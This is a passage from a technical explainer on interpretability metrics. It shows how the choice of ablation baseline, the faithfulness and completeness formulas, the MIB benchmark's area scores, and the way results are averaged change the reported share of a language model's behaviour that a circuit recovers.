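An optimised constant might do more than remove information. Li and Janson acknowledge that it may bring out mechanisms the model did not previously use for the task, although they think a model is unlikely to have many spare mechanisms for a complex task. They also checked whether the constants could produce the behaviour from unrelated components. On the name task, randomly chosen circuits had an average KL divergence of 2.7 nats after a short optimisation, against 0.18 for circuits chosen to perform well, so the constants were not responsible for most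 of the performance. Some spoofing can also remain if every possible value of an activation signals something specific, because then no constant is neutral.

### Better references give lower shares

Optimal ablation is a demanding lower reference because it performs well. The recovered share is one minus the remainder:

1 − (E − U) / (L − U).

Suppose the metric is a loss, and the explanation's loss E and the intact model's loss U stay fixed, with E above U. If the lower reference has loss L, the share recovered is 1 − (E − U) / (L − U), which falls as L falls towards U. The share changes with L at a rate of (E − U) / (L − U)², which is positive for every L except U. This rate is largest when L is close to U, so a slight improvement in a good reference can lower the share more than a large improvement in a bad one.

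A perfect explanation, with E equal to U, recovers 100% whatever the lower reference is. If an explanation outperforms the intact model, a better lower reference raises the share further above 100% instead of lowering it.

Li and Janson's averages over the 156 components give a rough idea of how much this choice matters. The table compares two explanations of a hypothetical component with exactly these average effects. One explanation leaves a KL divergence of 0.002 nats from the intact model, and the other leaves 0.01.

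| Method for the lower reference | KL divergence after ablation (nats) | Share with a gap of 0.002 | Share with a gap of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0.0584 | 97% | 83% |
| Resample ablation | 0.0559 | 96% | 82% |
| Mean ablation | 0.0405 | 95% | 75% |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.0296 | 93% | 66% |
| Optimal ablation | 0.0035 | 43% | −186% |

Both explanations look reasonably good when zero ablation is the reference, but optimal ablation shows that the one with the larger gap does worse than a well-chosen constant.

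The argument holds only if the explanation's own loss stays fixed. An SAE meets this condition because its reconstruction is the same whichever ablation the researcher compares it with, which is why using zero ablation for SAEs is controversial. To test a circuit, however, the researcher has to ablate everything outside it. Changing the ablation method therefore changes the circuit's loss as well as the lower reference, and the share recovered may go up or down.

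### The parenthesis classifier

Shuffling a model's outputs works like spoofing because it gives each input a confident answer that belongs to another input. The corresponding reference without spoofing is a constant predictor, which gives every input the same probabilities. An experiment Redwood Research published in 2022 shows how much the two references can differ.

The researchers applied causal scrubbing to a small transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. The model reads a string of up to 40 parentheses and decides whether they balance, as they do in "(())" but not in "())(". The experiment used random strings, 26% of which were balanced. The intact model classified 99.99% of these strings correctly, with a loss of 0.0003 nats.

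Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the model reads each string from right to left and tracks the proportion of opening parentheses so far. A balanced string has to pass two tests. In the count test, exactly half of the parentheses in the whole string must be opening ones. In the horizon test, the proportion must not exceed half at any point, since that would leave an opening parenthesis without a partner. According to the hypothesis, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) calculates the proportions and the MLPs turn them into test results. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 then carry the count test result to the position where the model gives its answer, and head 2.1 carries the horizon test result there.

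To check a claim such as "head 2.1 carries the horizon test", causal scrubbing replaces the head's output with its output on another string that has the same result on that test. Anything unimportant under the hypothesis comes from a random string. The researchers did this 2,000 times for each version of the hypothesis and compared the model's answers with the correct labels. They set 0% at the loss with shuffled labels, 4.30 nats. The last column of the table shows each share recalculated with a constant predictor as 0%.

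| Version of the hypothesis | Loss (nats) | Accuracy | Share over shuffling, as reported | Share over a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| A: heads 1.0 and 2.0 carry the count test, head 2.1 the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% | 88% | 9% |
| B: as A, but the count test also requires the string to start with "(" | 0.30 | 91% | 93% | 48% |
| C: as B, with heads 1.0 and 2.0 relying on head 0.0 | 0.55 | 87% | 88% | 4% |
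| D: as C, with head 0.0 storing the proportion along one direction | 0.53 | 87% | 88% | 8% |
| E: as B, with head 2.1 reading a separate horizon test at each position | 0.97 | 85% | 77% | −69% |
| F: as E, with a more accurate account of the proportions | 0.68 | 88% | 84% | −19% |
| D and F combined | 1.22 | 82% | 72% | −113% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 61% | 0% | −651% |

The combined version is the most complete. Its loss of 1.22 nats is close to the sum of the losses for D and F. The reported 72% is (4.30 − 1.22) / (4.30 − 0.0003).

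A constant predictor that always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573 nats.

The constant predictor's loss of 0.573 is less than half the combined hypothesis's loss of 1.22. With the constant predictor as the lower reference, the hypothesis recovers (0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003), or −113%. With shuffled labels as the lower reference, the constant predictor would recover 87%, even though it doesn't use the string or explain how the model works.

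Accuracy gives two more possible zero points. A predictor that always answers "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. Shuffled answers are right only 61% of the time, because shuffling sometimes pairs a "balanced" answer with an unbalanced string and vice versa.

| Metric | Share over shuffling | Share over a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 72% | −113% |
| Accuracy | 54% | 31% |

All four figures describe the same disturbed model. Loss gives both the highest and the lowest because the intact model is so confident. Shuffling makes its answer wrong 39% of the time, so a loss of 4.30 nats means about 11 nats per wrong answer. The model typically gave the right answer a probability of about 1 in 60,000 in those cases. Halving its logits would leave its accuracy unchanged but reduce the shuffled loss to about 2.15 nats. Half of the denominator behind the 72% therefore comes from confidence that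 doesn't affect which answer the model prefers.

A large denominator also makes differences between hypotheses look smaller. To check that head 0.0 mattered to version C, the researchers replaced its output with its output on a random string, and the share fell only from 88% to 84%. With the constant predictor as the reference, it would have fallen from 4% to roughly −20%. Either reference works for ranking hypotheses, since both calculations use the same losses and give the same order.

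Even the ranking can mislead. Two further variants of version E divided head 2.1's input at each position into parts and took the parts from different strings. Their shares were 84% and 81%, compared with 77% for E, although both made more specific claims than E. The researchers concluded that mixing the parts had diluted misleading evidence of imbalance, so they did not count the improvement as support for either variant.

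One of the researchers later said in a comment that the combined hypothesis did worse than a constant model, and that the original table should probably have included this comparison. The researcher still considered the result meaningful, because scrubbing preserves the variation in the model's outputs, and the model is so confident that each mistake scrubbing introduces is heavily penalised. The researcher expected the scrubbed model to do much better than a constant if its confidence were adjusted to suit its new error rate.

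The published figures are enough for a rough check. Suppose that we keep the scrubbed model's preferred answer on each string but always give that answer a probability of 82%, to match its accuracy. The loss would be

−(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18) = 0.471 nats,

which is better than the constant predictor's 0.573 and recovers 18% of the distance from there to the intact model. A more flexible adjustment might recover more. The defence is therefore right that the scrubbed model's answers still contain information about the strings. But if the explanation gets this adjustment, the lower reference should get it too. Shuffled answers contain no information about the labels, so the best adjustment would ignore them and use the label frequencies, which turns the shuffled reference into the constant predictor. A fair comparison gives something like 18%, far from the reported 72%.

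Another reader replied that it was fine to evaluate models in ways that make them look worse than rocks, but that researchers shouldn't expect anyone else to care about such numbers without very extensive justification. This seems fair. Shuffling suits Redwood Research's question of why the model makes its particular guesses. Most readers of "72% recovered" would instead assume that the hypothesis captures most of what lets the model tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones. The constant predictor is the right reference for that claim, and the result is poor against it.

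### Word frequencies and word pairs

For ordinary text, the best constant predictor gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency, and its loss is the entropy of those frequencies. A word-pair predictor instead uses the frequency of each token after the previous one. On text with the frequencies used to build it, the word-pair predictor cannot have a higher loss than the constant predictor, because extra information cannot make the best possible prediction worse. The difference between their losses is the mutual information between neighbouring tokens, which measures how much knowing one token helps predict the next. In practice, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and most never occur in the text that the researcher counts, so the predictor needs some way to estimate their probabilities.

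The table uses the running example, in which the intact model has a loss of 2 nats and the explanation has a loss of 3. It also assumes a loss of 7.5 nats for word frequencies.

| Lower reference | Loss (nats) | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Equal probability for all 50,000 tokens | 10.8 | 89% |
| Word frequencies | 7.5 | 82% |
| Word pairs | 5 | 67% |

A uniform guess is a weak reference for language, since even a model that ignored its context would give "the" a higher probability than "aardvark". A predictor based on word frequencies suits a claim that an explanation covers the model's use of context in general. For a narrower claim, such as one about induction heads, a better reference is a predictor that guesses each word from the previous one, using word-pair counts from other texts. This predictor cannot copy a sequence from earlier in the same text, as induction heads do, but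 it can predict many of the same tokens when the repeated phrase is common. Using it as the lower reference means that an explanation of induction heads gets no credit for those predictions.

On the name task, using a simple predictor as the baseline changes little. If each name is the right answer as often as it is the wrong one, a word-frequency predictor has an average logit difference of zero. *Interpretability in the Wild* implicitly uses that same value as the lower reference for its 87% figure.

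## Scoring a circuit against the full model

To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compare the result with the intact model. They call the outcome faithfulness but calculate it in at least three ways, only one of which accounts for how the fully ablated model performs.

The simplest is a plain ratio. Miller and colleagues write it out for the name task:

logit difference recovered = (circuit's logit difference / full model's logit difference) × 100.

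The score is the circuit's logit difference divided by the full model's, which makes zero the implicit lower reference. A score of 100% means that the two logit differences are equal, and a negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher logit than the right one. The 87% reported for the name-task circuit uses this formula.

*Interpretability in the Wild* defines faithfulness as |F(M) − F(C)|, where F is the average logit difference, M is the model and C is the circuit. A perfect score is zero. The measure has no reference point for a circuit that recovers nothing, so it doesn't give the share of the model's behaviour that the circuit recovers. The absolute value also hides whether the circuit scored lower or higher than the model.

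The third formula comes from Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, who built circuits out of SAE features:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average of any chosen metric, and ∅ is the empty circuit, a model with every component mean-ablated. Marks and colleagues describe m(∅) as the "prior" performance of a model that has information about the task but not the particular input.

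Their task was subject-verb agreement, where a model has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" and not "has". Suppose a simplified version uses only the verbs "is" and "are", and the fully ablated model's logit for "are" is 2 higher than its logit for "is" on every prompt. If "are" is correct for 75% of the prompts, the average logit difference, m(∅), is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1.0. If "are" is correct for 37.5% of them, m(∅) is −0.5. If each verb is correct for half the prompts, m(∅) is zero, and the normalised formula gives the same result as the plain ratio.

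Now suppose that the intact model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the circuit has one of 3.0.

| Formula | What it treats as zero | Result if m(∅) = 1.0 | Result if m(∅) = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ratio | No preference between the answers | 86% | 86% |
| Absolute difference | A perfect match with the model | 0.5 logits | 0.5 logits |
| Normalised | The fully ablated model | 80% | 87.5% |

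The normalised score is lower than the plain ratio when the ablated model already favours the right answer, and higher when it favours the wrong one. The difference is greater for poor circuits. With m(∅) at 1.0, an empty circuit would score 29% on the plain ratio. The normalised formula is therefore better for supporting a claim that particular components produce the behaviour, provided the researcher also reports m(∅).

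A score of exactly 1 means that the circuit's score equals the model's on either ratio, so the choice of lower reference makes no difference. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports a faithfulness of 1 on three tasks, with fewer nodes than two earlier methods needed. Few circuits match the model so closely, and the lower reference affects the scores of the rest.

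### Ablating the circuit itself

A circuit can match the model's score and still leave out half of what the model uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the example of a model with two identical parallel sub-circuits, either of which can produce the right answer alone. A circuit that includes only one of them has perfect faithfulness. GPT-2 small has some redundancy of this kind. When the researchers knocked out all the heads that normally copy the correct name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads compensated.

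The test for such omissions is to ablate the circuit and keep everything else. Marks and colleagues put the rest of the model, M∖C, into the same formula and call the result completeness:

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

A low completeness score is good, despite the name. *RelP* (2025), which introduces a method for finding circuits, describes the ideal circuit as having a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. In the example with m(∅) at 1.0, suppose that ablating the circuit reduces the model's logit difference from 3.5 to 1.2. Completeness is then 0.2/2.5, or 8%, so the circuit leaves little out. If the logit difference fell only to 2.8, completeness would be 72%, and the other components could do most of the task by themselves.

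This second test adds information only when components interact. If their effects were additive, the rest of the model would supply whatever the circuit did not, and the two scores would always sum to 100%.

| How the circuit and the rest of the model produce the behaviour | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up, and the circuit supplies 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Either is enough alone | 100% | 100% |
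| Both are necessary | 0% | 0% |

In the last case the circuit gets an ideal completeness score although it can't do the task. A single indispensable component would get the same score, so completeness can't replace faithfulness. Marks and colleagues found a large gap between the two tests in Pythia-70M, a small language model. Ablating only a few features from their circuits eliminated the model's performance, but a circuit needed somewhat under 100 nodes to recover most of it. When they used neurons instead of features, they had to ablate hundreds to eliminate performance, and a circuit needed about 1,500 to recover half of it.

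*Interpretability in the Wild* uses a stricter version of completeness. The researcher chooses any subset K of the circuit, removes it from both the circuit and the full model, and calculates |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|, which should be small for every K. An empty K gives the paper's measure of faithfulness, and setting K to the whole circuit gives the absolute value of the numerator in the completeness formula above. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search for large differences found some as high as 3.09, compared with the full model's logit difference of 3.56. A circuit that recovers 87% of the model's performance can therefore behave very differently from the model when the same heads are removed from both.

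The paper also tested a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that work against the correct name. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's, whereas the full circuit's was 0.46 away. By faithfulness alone, the simpler circuit was the better explanation, but it was much less complete when tested on random subsets and whole classes of heads. The search for bad cases found similarly large differences for both circuits.

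### Scoring a method at ten circuit sizes

Faithfulness also depends on how large a circuit the researcher allows. Marks and colleagues limited one circuit to 86 nodes so they could annotate it by hand, and its faithfulness was 0.21. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits with 5% of GPT-2's edges, the connections between components. On variants of the name task, circuits found by one common method scored between −0.85 and 0.40, even on the type of prompt used to find them.

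Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, avoid choosing a single size. One track of their benchmark compares methods for finding circuits, using the name task, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions. It works as follows:

1. The method under test gives each edge or node in a model an importance score.
2. The researchers build circuits with at most 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the model's edges, usually by keeping those with the highest scores. Including a node counts as including all its outgoing edges.
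3. They run each circuit and replace everything outside it with activations from a paired "counterfactual" prompt, typically one with a different correct answer.
4. They calculate the normalised faithfulness f of each circuit, with m as the difference between the logits of the two prompts' correct answers, and plot f against circuit size.
5. They calculate two areas from this curve.

The first area is the integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR), which is the area under the curve. The second is the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD), the area between the curve and a horizontal line at f = 1. If C_k is the circuit with a proportion k of the edges, then

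CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk,

with k running from 0 to 1. A higher CPR is better, while the ideal CMD is 0.

Mueller and colleagues took the formula for f from Marks and colleagues, preferring it to the absolute difference because it gives 0 and 1 a meaning. However, they ablate components differently from Marks and colleagues, so 0 means something different. When they replace every component, the model gives its answer to the counterfactual prompt. A circuit that leaves the two answers equally likely can therefore score about 50% instead of 0%, as in other claims about matched prompts.

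Because k is on a linear scale, large circuits dominate both areas. If straight lines join the ten points, the half-size circuit has 40% of the weight and the complete model, for which f is always 1, has 25%. The seven circuits with 10% of the edges or fewer together have 15%. This is why random circuits have a CPR of 0.25 for GPT-2 on the name task, the amount the complete model contributes by itself. A method whose circuits recovered nothing at sizes up to 1%, but matched the model at every larger size, would have a CMD of 0.014. A CMD close to zero is therefore weak evidence that a very small circuit can reproduce the behaviour, and readers interested in small circuits need to see the curve.

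### Components that lower performance

The benchmark has two measures because researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. One is to find the components that help the model do a task, and the other is to find every component with a strong effect, including those that make performance worse, such as the heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. *Interpretability in the Wild* speculates that these heads hedge the model's predictions, which would reduce its loss when it is wrong.

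Consider a model with three heads whose effects add up. With all three ablated, its logit difference is 1.0. Head A adds 3, head B adds 1 and head N subtracts 1.5, so the intact model again scores 3.5. A circuit with only A and B has a logit difference of 5.0 and a faithfulness of 4.0/2.5, or 160%. The table shows what happens when a researcher starts with the empty circuit and adds the heads in different orders, counting each head as a third of the model.

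| Order | One head | Two heads | Three heads | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful first: A, B, N | 120% | 160% | 100% | 1.10 | 0.43 |
| Largest effect first: A, N, B | 120% | 60% | 100% | 0.77 | 0.37 |

CPR favours the first order, which leaves out the opposing head for as long as possible. CMD favours the second, because 60% is closer to the model's score than 160%. Neither measure can detect omissions that cancel out. If the model also had a head that subtracted 1, leaving out both that head and B would not change the score.

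For CPR, Mueller and colleagues build circuits from the components with the highest scores, so harmful ones come last. For CMD, they rank components by the absolute value of their scores. A method's CPR and CMD therefore usually describe different circuits. If both were computed on the same circuits, CMD would be at least the distance between CPR and 1, because an average absolute deviation is at least as large as the size of the average deviation. One method had a CPR of 2.30 for GPT-2 on the name task, which would imply a CMD of at least 1.30 for the same circuits, but its reported CMD was 0.02.

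CMD is the right measure for a claim that a circuit explains what the model does. A high CPR shows that a method is good at finding helpful components, but a circuit that does far better than the model is a poor description of it. The highest CPR in the benchmark was 3.20, for Gemma-2 2B on the name task. With the full model's contribution removed, the smaller circuits had a weighted average faithfulness of about 390%.

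### Which methods did best

Exact patching, the most direct method in the benchmark, replaces the activation on one edge at a time and measures the effect. Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once from the model's gradients. Integrated gradients, a more accurate version, averages the gradients at several points between the original and counterfactual prompts, interpolating either the inputs or each component's activations. Li and Janson's learned mask is trained to keep the model's output the same with as few edges as possible. Information flow routes use no ablation and keep an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next component's input.

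The table shows a selection of results on the name task for GPT-2 Small and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, another small language model.

| Method | CMD, GPT-2 | CPR, GPT-2 | CMD, Qwen | CPR, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 2.30 | 0.49 | 1.21 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.03 | 1.20 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| Attribution patching, mean ablation | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.03 | 1.85 | 0.02 | 1.63 |
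| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.03 | 1.82 | 0.01 | 1.63 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Attribution patching, nodes only | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.31 |

On average across all tasks and models, integrated gradients on the inputs did best on both measures. The learned mask did about as well on CMD but worse on CPR. We would expect this from a method designed to preserve the model's behaviour, since its circuits score close to 1 rather than above 1. Circuits built from nodes did poorly, probably because each node uses up many edges.

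Exact patching's poor result on Qwen is more surprising. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Measuring edges one at a time may also be a poor guide to the effect of ablating many together.

Some of the differences come from the test itself. On GPT-2, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 when it used counterfactual prompts to find the circuit and 0.29 when it used mean ablation. Mueller and colleagues had expected this gap because they evaluate every circuit with counterfactual prompts. CMD also varies by task. For Llama-3.1 8B, the best CMD was 0.01 on the name task and 0.18 on the harder of two sets of school science questions.

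Since neither measure has a fixed best and worst value for a real model, the researchers also trained a small transformer to implement a known circuit for the name task. They scored each method by how often it ranked a random edge in this circuit above a random edge outside it. Integrated gradients on activations scored 0.81, followed by attribution patching with mean ablation at 0.78. Exact patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing. The evidence comes from one small model, but it suggests a method can produce faithful circuits in one model and fail to find the right edges in another.

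### Circuits made of individual neurons

Marks and colleagues found that circuits need far more neurons than SAE features, which made neurons look like a poor unit of explanation. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* challenges that conclusion, using the same agreement task and the same two formulas on Llama 3.1 8B. It argues that earlier comparisons used the wrong neurons. An MLP first computes a long list of hidden activations, applying a nonlinear function to each, and then combines them into a shorter output. The paper treats each hidden activation as a neuron, while earlier studies used each number in the output.

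For each of the four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of prompts to rank the neurons and 40 others to test the circuits. To test a circuit, they mean-ablated every neuron outside it and measured the logit difference between the singular and plural verbs. When they ranked neurons with integrated gradients, circuits of hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits of MLP outputs. When they used RelP instead, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each prompt position) were enough for near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, which made neuron circuits about as small as SAE circuits. Circuits of hidden activations were also roughly 100 times smaller than circuits of outputs in Gemma-2 2B, and substantially smaller in Gemma-2 9B.

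The empty circuit ablates only the nodes under test. For the 200-neuron result, those are MLP neurons, so the attention heads keep running and the denominator covers only what MLP neurons contribute to the choice of verb. The 200 neurons recover nearly all of that contribution, but they don't account for how the heads carry information about the subject to the verb's position.

The comparison between hidden activations and outputs is fair in this respect because both kinds of circuit have the same m(∅), and hence the same denominator. An MLP's output is a linear function of its hidden activations, so replacing all the activations with their means has the same effect as replacing the output with its mean. The denominator isn't shared in the paper's comparisons with attention outputs or with the residual stream, where the empty circuit removes something else.

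The main results use mean ablation, but the paper also reports a check with zero ablation. For this check, the researchers ranked the neurons without counterfactual prompts. Hidden activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

The paper also describes RelP as the best attribution method on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, but the evidence is weak. RelP's average CMD for Llama 3.1 was 0.08, the same as ordinary attribution patching with counterfactual prompts, while integrated gradients on the inputs averaged 0.10. RelP did better than attribution patching on arithmetic and the harder science questions, and worse on the other two sets of multiple-choice questions.

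The circuit's connections were much less sparse. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the researchers removed edges between them and measured faithfulness again. They needed about 100,000 edges to reach just over 80% faithfulness, far too many for a person to inspect.

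## How procedure and averaging change the percentage

Two researchers can agree on a circuit, a metric and both reference scores and still report very different percentages. They may differ in the details of the ablation or in how they combine the results from many prompts into one number. Miller and colleagues tested how much this matters by repeating a well-known experiment with these details changed.

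In this experiment, *Interpretability in the Wild* scored its name-task circuit at 87%. The circuit's 26 attention heads mainly carry out three steps. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer later heads away from "John", and the "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Each head belongs to the circuit only at particular positions in the prompt. To score the circuit, the researchers mean-ablated every other combination of head and position, using means from prompts with three unrelated names, and left the MLPs running.

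Miller and colleagues list six choices behind an experiment like this:

- how finely to divide the model into parts
- whether to ablate whole components (nodes), the connections between them (edges) or complete paths from input to output
- what replacement value to use
- whether to treat each token position separately
- whether to remove information from a normal run or restore it to a corrupted one
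- whether to do this to the circuit or to everything outside it

They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

### Changing the name-task experiment

The circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild* specifies which heads are connected, but the 87% comes from ablating whole heads. A head that isn't ablated sends its output to every later component, including those it has no connection to in the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections instead, the average share was much higher, close to 150% according to their blog post about the paper. Ablating connections tests the proposed circuit more directly, and the circuit does worse on this test, since 150% is further from 100% than 87% is. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns more generally that keeping all of a component's outgoing connections can make a circuit look better than it is,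 because the circuit can use connections that the discovery method didn't identify.

Replacing mean ablation with resample ablation lowered the scores. The difference was statistically significant when the researchers ablated heads but not when they ablated connections. The scores also fell when the researchers ignored token positions, so that each head was in the circuit at every position or at none.

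The number of prompts averaged also mattered. The original experiment used about seven prompts per template, and the share rose steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. In the blog post they say that about four prompts were enough to reproduce the 87%, and they suspect a coding oversight. The public version of the original code divides the requested number of prompts among the templates, so a request for 100 prompts would leave each of the 15 templates with about seven. Miller and colleagues attribute the trend to traces of particular names that remain in a mean over a few prompts and push the model towards particular wrong answers. This would also help explain why resampling gave lower scores, since a mean over one prompt is a resampled activation.

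The mix of prompts also affected the percentage. Half of the possible prompts mention the right name second, as in the example above, and the other half mention it first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for"). The circuit scored consistently higher when the right name came second. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports a similar pattern for circuits found automatically. In one comparison, four circuits found on different kinds of prompt all scored between 32 and 45 percentage points higher when the right name came second. The same circuit would therefore get a different average on a dataset with more prompts of one kind.

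Finally, the 87% comes from averaging before dividing. When Miller and colleagues instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages, they got substantially higher results.

The percentages for individual prompts varied widely. Some were in the tens of thousands, and even the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Few were close to 100%. Miller and colleagues argue that a good circuit should have a low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, the researcher may have selected it partly because its very high and very low scores cancel out. They recommend reporting the worst case alongside the average.

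### Two more circuits and a compiled model

The same sensitivity appeared in two other published circuits. One belongs to a small attention-only model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions. In the original experiment, which ignored token positions, the circuit answered 58% of prompts correctly, compared with 56% for the full model. Scores dropped sharply when Miller and colleagues kept each component only at the positions specified in the circuit. On the name task, the same restriction had raised scores, so neither procedure is always more lenient.

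The other circuit helps the language model Pythia-2.8B recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Switching from mean to resample ablation reduced the circuit's accuracy to zero. The lower reference fell too. Mean-ablating the whole model left about 33% accuracy, the same as guessing, while resampling left 0%. The replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, so resampling pushed the model towards a wrong answer. Miller and colleagues don't think this refutes the original claim, which was about where in the model recall happens. Ablating the circuit destroyed performance with either method.

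Nobody knows the correct circuit for a real model, so Miller and colleagues also used Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One program outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input "y, x, z, x, w", the answers are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5. The compiled model has a connection from the input to an attention head in the second layer, and the head uses only the position of each character from this connection.

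Whether this connection belongs in the circuit depends on the ablation. Resample ablation replaces the positions with identical ones from another prompt, so the model works just as well and the circuit doesn't need the connection. Zero ablation erases the positions, so the circuit does need it. In their 2023 work on automated circuit discovery, Conmy and colleagues used the circuits required under zero ablation as the correct answers, but tested three discovery methods that used or approximated resampling, so the methods appeared to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues changed the correct answers to the circuits required under resampling. They also adapted two of the methods, which had worked with whole components, to work with individual connections, as the third already did. All three then matched the correct circuits exactly.

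Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't define a task until the researcher also specifies the ablation. For the name task, they suggest zero ablation if the circuit should include whatever makes the model output a name at all, and mean ablation if it only has to choose the right name. A reader of the blog post objected that a mean taken over ordinary web text would also remove the information that a name should come next, and they agreed that their wording was imprecise. The task definition therefore also has to include the dataset used to compute the mean. When the circuit determines a choice, for example by specifying connections or positions, they say the test should match it. For other choices, they recommend describing the exact procedure, since there is often no clearly correct one.

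### Two ways to average

The order of averaging and dividing is the easiest of these choices to check, because checking it requires no new runs of the model. Suppose a dataset has only two prompts.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's logit difference | 4 | 0.1 | 2.05 |
| Circuit's logit difference | 3 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Share recovered | 75% | 500% | 288% |

The mean of the two ratios is 288%, but the ratio of the two means is 1.75/2.05, or 85%. The same four measurements put the circuit far above the model by the first method and slightly below it by the second.

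The ratio of means is itself a weighted average of the shares. If prompt i has denominator dᵢ and share rᵢ, then

ratio of means = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = dᵢ / Σd.

In the example, the first prompt gets 98% of the weight and the second gets 2%, whereas the mean of ratios gives them 50% each. In general,

mean of ratios − ratio of means = −Cov(r, d) / (mean of d),

where Cov(r, d) is the covariance between the shares and the denominators. The two averages are equal if every prompt has the same denominator. When the average denominator is positive, the mean of ratios is higher if the circuit tends to recover larger shares on prompts with smaller denominators. Miller and colleagues' result therefore means that the name-task circuit recovers relatively more where the model's own preference is weak.

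It also explains the outliers. GPT-2 small prefers the right name on 99.3% of prompts and the wrong one on the rest, so its logit difference is bound to be close to zero on a few. If the logit difference on a prompt is 0.01 for the model and 3 for the circuit, the share is 30,000%. One such prompt in a dataset of 1,000 adds 30 percentage points to the mean of ratios but changes the ratio of means by less than 0.1 points.

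Miller and colleagues use an invented case to show another way the ratio of means can go wrong. In a version with rounder numbers, a model has a logit difference of +1 on 501 prompts and −1 on 499, while the circuit's is always +1. The model's average is 0.002, so the ratio of means is 50,000%, while the mean of ratios is 0.2%. Neither figure is informative, because the model has almost no average preference for the circuit to recover. The mean of ratios is unreliable when the denominator for any single prompt is close to zero, and the ratio of means is unreliable when the average denominator is close to zero.

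Both averages can also hide errors that cancel. If the model has a logit difference of 3.5 on each of two prompts and the circuit has 7 on one and 0 on the other, the shares are 200% and 0%. Either way of averaging gives 100%, although the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt.

### Choosing an average

Miller and colleagues consider the mean of ratios "the more natural metric". *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) prefers the ratio of means, which it calls the inner expectation, for two reasons. Discovery methods add up each connection's effects over all prompts, so a score based on sums measures what they are designed to achieve. The paper also found that the very poor scores on prompts with small denominators came from the metric rather than from major defects in the circuit.

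The first reason seems weak, since a score that suits the discovery method may still be wrong for the claim. The second is more persuasive. The ratio of means is the right choice for a claim about the model's average performance on a dataset, because it is calculated from average performance. Researchers who work with loss usually calculate it this way without comment. For example, McDougall and colleagues' 76.9% for the copy-suppression head is calculated from two average KL divergences.

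The mean of ratios suits a claim about the typical prompt if no denominator is close to zero. Suppose the model's logit difference is 8 on half of the prompts and 1 on the other half, and a circuit recovers everything on the first half and nothing on the second. The ratio of means is 89%, because it gives more weight to the prompts the model answers confidently. The mean of ratios is 50%, which better describes a circuit that fails on half of the prompts.

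If the claim is that the circuit reproduces the model on each prompt, deviations in opposite directions shouldn't cancel. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* defines a measure that averages |1 − r| over the prompts. It equals 100% for the circuit that recovers 200% and 0%, but it is as sensitive to small denominators as the mean of ratios. Dividing the average absolute gap by the average size of the denominator avoids both the cancellation and this sensitivity. The result is still 100% for that circuit. For the two prompts in the table, it is (1 + 0.4) / (4 + 0.1), or 34%, while the ratio of means leaves a remainder of 15%.

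*Query Circuits* (2025) looks for a separate circuit for each user question, so the denominator for each circuit's share comes from only one prompt. It found the normalised faithfulness score unreliable on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and proposes replacing it. The score's instability also makes it hard to tell whether a circuit improves as it grows. For a single question, the simplest remedy would be to report the logit differences themselves.

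With many prompts, there are several ways to handle the ones with near-zero denominators:

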